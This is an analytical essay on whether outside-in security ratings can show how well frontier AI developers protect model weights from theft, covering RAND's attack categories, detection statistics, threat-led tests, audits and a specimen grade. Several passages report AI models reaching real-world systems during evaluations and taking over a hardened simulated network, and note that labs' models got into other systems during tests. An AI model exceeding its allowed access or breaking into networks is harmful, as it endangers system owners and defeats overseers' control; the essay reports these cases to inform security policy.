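The SL5 Task Force is trying to close that gap. In a May talk, *Security* (2025), one of its leaders described about 40 people from across the industry who wanted to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the number at more than 50, including decision-makers at AI labs, data center operators and chip providers. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), released in March and updated in June, lists 43 requirements and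 aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan for them years in advance. A scan of a company's internet addresses reveals almost nothing about any of them.

### What an outsider can see of each attack

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories and found evidence that attackers have used the vast majority of them. A method counts if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other methods to finish the theft. Experts scored how feasible each method is for each class of attacker, assuming the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defenses. Eight methods are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states.

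The table sorts the methods by how visible they are, based on the signals that raters collect and the public traces that researchers such as Wiz search for. RAND doesn't sort them this way.

| Category and number of methods | Visible to a scan | Partly visible through public traces | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Public servers with known flaws | Mentions of software in job advertisements | Flaws that nobody has published, flaws in internal software |
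| Misusing existing logins (4) | Remote login services open to the internet | Leaked passwords, names of staff to deceive | Which passwords still work and what they open |
| Breaking the access control system (4) | Outdated encryption on public login pages | Published flaws in login products the company is known to use | Secret backdoors, stolen master keys |
| Going around the main defenses (3) | Databases open to anyone | Keys posted on GitHub by accident | Spare copies of the weights on internal machines |
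| AI-specific attacks (5) | Public servers running AI software with known flaws | Answers from the public product, which can help a rival imitate the model | Tampered training software |
| Reaching protected data and networks (3) | Nothing | Nothing | Wiretaps, signals leaking from equipment, attacks on disconnected networks |
| Physical access (7) | Nothing | Locations of some offices and data centers | Guards, locks, planted devices |
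| Supply chain (3) | Nothing | Names of some suppliers, and their own public faults | Tampered hardware or updates, what each supplier can reach |
| Recruiting or pressuring people (5) | Nothing | Staff profiles and job advertisements | Bribes, blackmail, planted applicants |

A scan of the developer can detect part of the danger in five of the nine categories. The other four contain 18 of the 38 methods. RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied most on these four categories, so there is no agreed estimate of how much the defenses against those 18 methods matter.

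The measures become harder to see from outside at higher security levels. At SL1 and SL2, an outsider can check whether a company updates its public servers and whether it runs a bug-bounty program. From SL3 upward, most of the new measures concern what each person inside the company can do.

One of these measures is internal access control. RAND recommends that developers reduce the number of people who can use the weights and require them to work through software that prevents copying. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. An outside scan can't show how many people have access.

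Limits on outgoing data are just as hidden. They can slow the theft of a frontier model's weights over a network because the weights take up terabytes. If a model takes up two terabytes and a device at the edge of the protected network lets out at most 10 kilobytes per second, sending the whole model would take more than six years. At 10 megabytes per second, it would take a little over two days. Both systems could look identical to a customer who gets a few paragraphs of text from the model. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they don't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. These limits also don't stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a disk.

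Hardware is even harder to judge from outside, because a server with a tampered chip responds to a scan exactly like a clean one. At SL4, RAND calls for an audit of the source code that runs on devices' hardware. At SL5, it recommends that a developer buy hardware only from an extremely reliable supplier or make it in-house.

The SL5 benchmark also includes keeping weights on a network with no outside connection, except for weights being used to serve customers. Such a network has no public internet address, so a scanner finds nothing, just as it would if the company kept the weights on an unguarded offline disk.

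### The recorder in the conference room

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in a company conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. The room had no camera at the time, but others in the office had recorded the engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September. He had no authority to enter it. The company then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says it showed him checking behind the television.

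According to the criminal complaint, he also used a workplace tool to look up the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and left a bag containing a second recorder elsewhere in the building. The complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings, and he is charged with intercepting conversations, not with spying for a foreign state. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

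If the accusation is true, placing the recorder would not have changed OpenAI's outside grade, because the weakness was an employee who could enter a room without permission. The evidence came from a search of the room, office cameras and internal records. RAND's list includes the placement of portable devices, but no rater has a signal for it.

Recording a meeting threatens research ideas more directly than model weights, which run to terabytes and can't be stolen that way. RAND covers the theft of research ideas separately in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which lists 44 methods for stealing the techniques that improve AI systems and notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these techniques. But a recording could also help someone steal the weights, for instance by revealing who has access to them or which defenses the staff consider weak.

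Outside contractors raise a similar problem. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Using a model isn't the same as copying its weights, but the case shows how someone can reach a restricted system through access the company granted. A scan of Anthropic's servers wouldn't have revealed what the contractor could reach.

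### Forty years of data would not be enough

A new score designed specifically for frontier developers would be hard to validate. To validate it as they do ordinary scores, raters would need a record of thefts, but espionage is scarce in the breach data and there are very few frontier developers. Observing eight developers for five years would give 40 developer-years of data, whereas Sohval had 16,583 breaches to work with.

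The chance that nobody detects a theft in that time is

P(no detected theft) = (1 − r × d)ⁿ

Here r is the yearly risk that a given developer suffers a theft, d is the share of thefts that someone detects and makes public, and n is the number of developer-years. Suppose that d is one in five and n is 40. If r is 5 percent, the yearly chance of a public theft is 1 percent, and the chance of no public theft in 40 developer-years is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67 percent. If r is 20 percent, the yearly chance of a public theft is 4 percent, and the chance of none in 40 developer-years is 0.96⁴⁰, or 20 percent.

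A clean record is therefore about 3.4 times as likely if the risk is 5 percent as if it is 20 percent. Someone who first considered the two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 77 percent. That leaves almost one chance in four that the risk is 20 percent, which would mean each developer loses its weights once every five years on average.

The result depends heavily on how many thefts come to light:

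| Share of thefts detected | Chance of a clean record if the yearly risk is 5% | If the yearly risk is 20% | How strongly a clean record favors the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13% | 0.01% | 970 to 1 |
| Half | 36% | 1.5% | 25 to 1 |
| One in five | 67% | 20% | 3.4 to 1 |
| One in twenty | 90% | 67% | 1.4 to 1 |

Nobody knows what share of well-resourced state attacks becomes public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the attacks they knew of had never become public. Even one in five may therefore be too high an estimate, especially since these experts could count only the attacks they had heard about.

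The formula also assumes that the developer-years are independent, so a theft from one developer doesn't change the chance of a theft from another. This is unrealistic, because an unpublished flaw in software that all eight use could expose them all in the same year. In the extreme case, where all eight always suffer and detect thefts together, there are only five independent observations instead of 40, and the clean record favors the lower risk by just 1.2 to 1.

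Showing that a score separates good developers from bad ones is harder than estimating the average risk. Suppose the new score works extremely well, so that the four developers with good grades each have a 5 percent yearly risk of theft and the four with bad grades each have a 20 percent risk. If one theft in five is detected, we should expect one detected theft among all eight developers in five years. There is a 36 percent chance of detecting none. If exactly one is detected, there is about a one in five chance that it happened at a developer with a good grade, and the score would then look worthless even though it works.

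Evidence accumulates slowly with time. At the same detection rate, it would take about 97 clean developer-years, or 12 years for eight developers, to favor the lower risk by 20 to 1. By then their systems, their staff and probably the companies on the list would have changed.

### Why a bad grade counts for more than a good one

Since nobody can test a rating against thefts of weights, the case for using one has to rest on an argument about how thefts happen. The most promising argument is that a bad outside grade can count against a developer even though a good one can't certify it:

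1. A thief needs only one working route to the weights.
2. Some routes start at systems that a scan can check, and others don't.
3. If a route that starts at a visible system is open, a state can find and use it.
4. A developer with such an open route is therefore not secure against states.
5. Closing every visible route does little to close the hidden ones.
6. A clean scan therefore doesn't show that a developer is secure against states.

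RAND supports the first premise. It says that the categories of attack are often independent paths to the weights, and warns that extra investment against one doesn't make up for gaps in another. For example, excellent protection against hackers doesn't stop an employee from leaving with a disk. The second premise follows from the table of attacks, and the theft from Equifax supports the third. The fifth rests on the weak correlations between visible faults and other security problems, and on the fact that different people usually look after web servers and data center guards.

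The same reasoning works in terms of probability. Let v be the chance that all the visible routes hold against a given attacker, and h the chance that the hidden routes hold too, given that the visible ones did. Then

chance that the weights are safe = v × h

If an outsider finds an open route and estimates a 30 percent chance that the visible defenses will hold, the weights can't be more than 30 percent likely to be safe, however good the hidden defenses are. If the scan finds no problems and the visible defenses are almost certain to hold, the chance that the weights are safe is about the same as the chance that the hidden defenses will hold, and the scan reveals very little about that.

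If a bad grade makes a developer less likely to be secure, a good grade must make it more likely to be secure, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose that 90 percent of developers able to withstand a state would get an A, as would 60 percent of those unable to. A buyer who initially gives a developer a 5 percent chance of being secure should raise that to about 7 percent after an A and lower it to about 1 percent after a worse grade. These percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever good public hygiene is common among companies that a state could still steal from.

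The argument also applies better to individual findings than to grades. A thief looks for the weakest point, but a rating is a weighted sum, so well-managed certificates can make up for an exposed database. Birch, the invented company with 5,000 addresses, got an A while five of its databases were exposed. Another company can get a C for a hundred small faults, none of which would let anybody in. A confirmed open database should therefore count against a developer more than a low overall grade does.

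### Distance from the weights

The step from the third premise to the fourth holds only if a visible opening leads to the weights, and often it won't. For example, a company may have a forgotten web server that holds only an old conference program and isn't connected to anything else.

A security finding can look less serious once someone examines its surroundings. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that rechecked 9,967 problems graded highly severe in companies' cloud systems. The agent changed the grade of 75 percent of them, mostly downward. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from beyond the system with the reported problem, presumably including what that system was connected to. An outside rater has no access to such evidence. The verdicts are the agent's own, so they don't prove that an attacker would have failed,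 but they suggest that a severity label alone is a poor guide to the danger.

However, attackers rarely need to start near their goal. The Equifax thieves went from a dispute website to 48 unrelated databases, and Hacktron went from a forum to the accounts of OpenAI's employees. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Security researcher Mark Dowd, quoted by RAND, says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and that finding a particular bug in it is a detail. If he is right, even a forgotten server without a known flaw is a liability.

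Both objections depend on how well the developer has separated the peripheral system from the rest of its network, which an outsider can't tell. With good separation, a break-in goes no further than the peripheral system, as may have happened when Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems. Without it, a minor server can be the first step toward the weights.

So the fourth step is too strong. A confirmed opening doesn't prove that a state can reach the weights, but it is a good reason to doubt the developer until the developer explains where the opening leads. It is fair to expect that explanation, because only the developer can check its network. An expired certificate is much weaker evidence, since it seldom opens any route.

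### Does AI hacking change the picture?

These arguments assume that mainly states and large criminal groups have the resources for a skilled intrusion, which is becoming less true. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports that two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. AISI had spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate weak path for the models to find, but this one didn't.

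*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs of the test. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

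This arguably makes outside-in ratings more useful, because raters look for old weaknesses on public servers. When an attack costs $168, attackers can afford to try every opening they see, so they will probably find faults that might have gone unnoticed for years. In November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers could now discover and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on an unprecedented scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

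AI also weakens the objection about distance. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute's simulated attacks begin after the attacker has initial access to the network. Zero Energy therefore tested how far an intruder can get after gaining access, not how to gain it. If a model can cheaply turn that access into control of a well-secured network, an attacker who breaks into the forgotten web server has an easier route to the weights than before.

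But the same result is a reason to trust good grades less. Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices for defending a network, and the models still found routes that its builders hadn't planned. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. A scan can't reveal a route that an attacker works out on the spot. Attackers with modest budgets may soon manage what only OC3 or OC4 operations could do when RAND drew up its classes. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the RAND report, expects AI models to strengthen less well-resourced adversaries in this way and proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

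The large number of newly discovered flaws could also make scans less informative. According to the NCSC's head, large technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. After each of these updates, a scanner that reads version numbers will flag nearly every company that hasn't installed it yet. The time a company takes to clear its flags will then be a better indicator of its security than the number of flags.

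The AISI result may not fully apply to frontier developers. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A developer with an alert security team might have stopped them, as Anthropic did when it cut off Cathedral's agents on the day it learned of them. GPT-6 Astra also did less well on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test by the security company Irregular, it solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category, "elite". The test didn't include the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

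On balance, AI hacking makes a bad grade more worrying. A confirmed opening at a frontier developer is now an urgent matter for a buyer, because anyone with a capable model and a few hundred dollars might use it. AI hacking also makes a good grade less reassuring, and a clean scan still leaves out the 18 methods in RAND's list that work through people, buildings, suppliers and protected networks. A state with an agent on the developer's staff, for example, may not need to hack in.

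## What a credible rating would need beyond outside observation

Outsiders can't see most of the defenses that would stop a state, so a credible rating needs evidence that only the developer or a government can provide. The table compares four rating designs, from the least access to the most. The last column gives a rough estimate of the most capable attacks, on RAND's scale, that each design could judge a lab's security against.

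| Design | What it adds to a scan | Attacks it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | Security policies, bug-bounty terms, job advertisements, incident disclosures | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) |
| Authorized attack tests | Proof of which routes work and how fast the defenders react | Organized crime (OC3), the hacking part of standard state operations (OC4) |
| Confidential inspection | Access lists, logs, network plans, interviews with staff | Organized crime and insiders (OC3), part of OC4 |
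| Inspection with government help | Secret knowledge of state methods and past intrusions | Standard state operations (OC4), tentatively top-priority ones (OC5) |

### Reading what developers publish

A rater could combine its scan with everything a developer publishes about security. Safety frameworks state what level of protection the company aims for. Bug-bounty terms list the systems that outsiders may attack and whether the company promises not to sue them. Job advertisements for insider-threat investigators suggest that the company is building a program against spies among its staff, though not that the program works. Reviewing these documents costs little, needs no permission, and can reveal gaps that no scan would, such as the exception for insiders in Anthropic's standard.

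There is little evidence that reading such documents predicts break-ins. MSCI gave Equifax a zero before the theft, drawing on the company's policies, but that is one case. Documents can also mislead, and Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They add that a developer can protect its public product well while leaving its weights and internal code exposed. They also report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

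A rater could grade incident disclosures by how much they explain instead of counting them. The grade could depend on whether the company describes which systems the intruders reached, how long they stayed, and which logs it checked before concluding that they got no further.

Public evidence can help a buyer judge a developer's protection against ordinary criminals. It can also show that a developer doesn't claim to stop attacks by states, as with all four companies that made security claims in 2025.

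### Letting hired attackers go all the way

Banks let hired attackers go much further than bug-bounty programs allow, in exercises called threat-led penetration tests. British regulators have run a program of these tests, called CBEST, since 2014, and require the tests for firms that matter to the whole financial system. The European Union's version is TIBER-EU. Under the EU's DORA law, selected financial firms must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025).

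The European Central Bank's *What is TIBER-EU?* describes tests tailored to each firm. A bank being tested first chooses which critical functions to include, and the supervising authority approves the choice. A threat intelligence company then works out who would attack that bank and how. A separate team of testers, the red team, carries out those attacks on the bank's live systems. A few people at the bank know about the test, but the staff who defend its systems don't, so the test measures their real reactions. Finally, the bank and the testers review the results and plan repairs.

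An AI developer could use the same procedure with its weights as the target. The testers might start from an ordinary employee's account and try to reach a harmless marker file stored beside the weights, so they never have to copy the weights. A rater would learn how far they got, how long they went unnoticed and which defense stopped them.

The evidence that these tests work comes mostly from the people who run them. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* asserts that CBEST gives "strong assurance". The tests do find faults. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that the 2025 results showed firms often configured their systems poorly. This is a mixed result for a program in its second decade, because it suggests that the tests are better at finding basic weaknesses than at getting firms to eliminate them. The Bank of England itself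 warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying weaknesses in place, according to Rowe's *Bank of England on cyber defences*.

The tests also don't produce a grade. TIBER-EU has no pass or fail. The authority attests only that the test "was conducted in accordance with the requirements", according to the model certificate in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance. A bank could earn that certificate even if the testers took everything they wanted. An AI developer could truthfully advertise a similar certificate, and many customers would misread it as proof of good security.

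A failed attack is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that each test has the same chance p of reaching the weights, and that the tests are independent. The chance that n tests all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p at which that would still happen one time in 20 is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At one test every three years, three failed tests would take at least six years, and p could still be 63 percent. After ten failures, it could be 26 percent. It takes 59 failures to bring it down to 5 percent. AI agents may make that many tests affordable, given that a run against AISI's hardest network cost $168. But even 59 failures would be evidence only about attackers who resemble the testers. Testers can send deceptive emails and try to talk their way into a building, but they can't blackmail an engineer or spend four years getting a spy hired.

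### Inspecting in confidence and publishing a grade

An auditor with inside access can examine defenses that an attack test never reaches. The auditor could count the people able to use the weights, test the limits on outgoing data by trying to send out a dummy file, and compare the access logs with the list of approved staff. The auditor could also look for forgotten copies of the weights. Brundage and colleagues mention that developers sometimes transfer custom weights to a customer-controlled data center, where the developer's precautions may not apply.

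Brundage et al. offer the most detailed plan for such audits, which defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits of AI developers (Fortune, 2026).

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What the auditors could still miss |
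|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, because they mostly accept the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Faults in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
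| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. AAL-4 would include unannounced visits, rewards for whistleblowers and the destruction of sample hardware to check for tampering.

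An assurance level measures how confident auditors are in their findings, not how secure the company is. Auditors could be very confident that a developer guards its weights badly. A rating of protection against theft therefore needs two values, such as SL3 for the protection and AAL-2 for the auditors' confidence in that finding.

Nobody has yet shown that this design works for assessing the security of model weights. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, an independent evaluator, among the first AAL-1 audits, but that review assessed the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. They consider ordinary security audits mature, but think the assessment of protections for weights is far less developed.

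The design allows one test that doesn't depend on records of thefts. A second team could get the same access and grade the developer without knowing the first team's result. If the teams often disagreed, neither grade would deserve much trust. Agreement would show that the grades are consistent, though both could still be wrong in the same way.

The biggest difficulty is knowing whether the auditors have seen everything. Brundage and colleagues point out that someone can carry model weights out of a data center on a USB stick. When a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors do. This is stricter than the approach of the AI Safety Index, which dropped the question about weights.

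Inspection also creates a new target, because an audit firm with notes on several developers' weaknesses would interest the same intelligence services that want the weights. Auditors can reduce this danger by working only at the company's offices and on its devices, and by each seeing only part of the system. The results also go out of date. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

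### Bringing in a government

A private auditor can check whether a developer has the defenses on RAND's list, but probably doesn't know which of them a foreign intelligence service can already bypass. Intelligence agencies know more because they investigate intrusions that never become public. They could tell auditors which methods a rival service is using, warn of a compromised hardware supplier, or check whether a job applicant has ties to a foreign state. Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 would need government involvement, partly to provide this kind of information.

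American policy has moved somewhat in this direction. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026 calls on the government to work with companies to harden information systems and protect intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Such collaboration is still far from a rating of companies' security.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, goes further. Defense, intelligence, health and other agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Theft of model weights isn't a listed hazard, so the framework would address it only if the agencies required protection against it as a safeguard. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal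 staff do at large banks and in weapons factories.

Outsiders can hardly judge how well such inspection works, because governments keep much of their record against espionage secret. The public part gives reason for caution, since Soviet spies took bomb designs from the wartime American atomic program, which the government itself ran and guarded.

The greatest risk is that the government has its own reasons to distort the grade. It may buy the developer's models for its armed forces, or want a national champion to look strong. Its agencies may also leave a software flaw out of their advice because they use it for spying. Foreign customers would have reason to doubt the result, and nobody could check a grade that depended on classified evidence. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to hire enough experts and partly to avoid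 concentrating power. For grading defenses against theft by states, a private auditor with security-cleared staff would probably work best. The agencies would give the auditor information, but the auditor alone would decide the grade.

### What six companies have agreed to

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on frontier models, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

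On December 3, the companies each pledged to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work.

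As reported, the accord doesn't mention the theft of weights. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the auditors will "monitor model safety". Several companies had disclosed that their models got into other systems during tests, and the controls are meant to prevent that. An auditor could therefore meet the commitment without examining how a company keeps thieves out. Some controls, such as limits on outgoing data, would restrain both thieves and misbehaving models. Requiring the auditors to check protections against theft would be a small step while the companies are still hiring them.

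Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from strict qualifications, but the objection is sound, because a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favorable report.

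### Who pays for the grade

Credit ratings show how payment can distort a grade. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have mostly paid the agencies that rate their bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most favorable one. The agencies gave top grades to many bundles that later collapsed. They had reputations to protect, but each also knew that a strict grade could send the client to a competitor.

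Shopping among auditors inflates a developer's grade even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer deserves to fail, and each auditor independently has a 20 percent chance of passing it by mistake. If the developer can consult three auditors and publish the best result, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. With five auditors it is 67 percent. The remedy is to register every audit before it begins, so that readers can see the failures too, or to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor.

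Outside-in ratings are less exposed to this problem, because subscribers pay for most of them and a company can't choose its rater. But the raters also sell services to the companies they rate.

Auditors of frontier developers would find it unusually hard to stay independent because there are so few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A specialist firm that audited eight developers for equal fees would get 12.5 percent of its income from each, so losing any one of them would hurt it financially. Many of the best experts also own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

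The paper lists several ways to fund audits other than payment by the audited company, including payment by insurers or business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. It doesn't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. Insurers have good reason to want accurate grades because they lose money if a grade is too generous. But an insurer would care about the losses its policy covers, and much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on the public. A levy is probably better for this purpose, provided an independent body chooses the auditors and can dismiss them for careless work.

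### Should the grade be public?

Only a public grade would let outsiders compare developers, and it would make a poor grade harder for managers to ignore. If publication were optional, companies would publish good grades and withhold the rest, so they would have to commit to publishing before the inspection begins.

The argument for keeping grades secret is that attackers could use a low one to choose which developer to target. Companies may also hide problems from an inspector whose verdict could drive away customers. TIBER-EU puts learning ahead of a pass-or-fail verdict. Auditors may fear a lawsuit if a bad grade lowers a company's share price, and Brundage and colleagues worry that this fear could lead auditors to avoid the riskiest clients.

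British bank regulators once shared CBEST results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters, but since 2023 they have also published the common weaknesses without naming firms. This compromise would work less well for AI developers, because readers could guess which of eight companies a finding concerned.

Publishing a broad grade and keeping the findings confidential seems best. A state that wants a developer's weights will investigate the company anyway and would learn little from a single grade, but a list of faults could save it months. Criminals might learn more from the grade, so the developer should get time to repair serious faults before publication. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair.

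### A specimen rating

A summary of this kind has to be precise, because readers tend to apply a bare grade to whatever worries them. This is what a rating might look like for Cedar, an invented developer:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Grade | SL3 for protection of model weights against theft |
| Scope | All copies of the weights of Cedar's two most capable models. The grade doesn't cover older models, research ideas, customer data or the models' behavior. |
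| Evidence | A four-month inspection of access lists, logs and three data centers; 40 staff interviews; a ten-week attack test that began from an employee's account; a scan of Cedar's public systems |
| Attacker class | Applies to attacks up to organized crime and malicious insiders (OC3). We don't expect the defenses to stop a standard state operation (OC4) and did not assess top-priority ones (OC5). |
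| Confidence | We think there is an 85 percent chance that the defenses would stop an OC3 operation lasting one year. This is the judgment of five inspectors, not a statistic from past thefts. Our assurance level is AAL-2, so we can't rule out deliberate concealment. |
| Date | We collected the evidence from March 1 to June 30, 2027. The grade expires on June 30, 2028, or earlier if Cedar moves the weights or discovers an intrusion. |
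| Open faults | Cedar has repaired two of the three serious faults we found and has agreed to repair the third by September 30, 2027. Its board and regulator have the full report. |
| Independence | An industry levy paid for this rating, and an oversight body chose us. Cedar has registered no other audit of its weights since 2025. |
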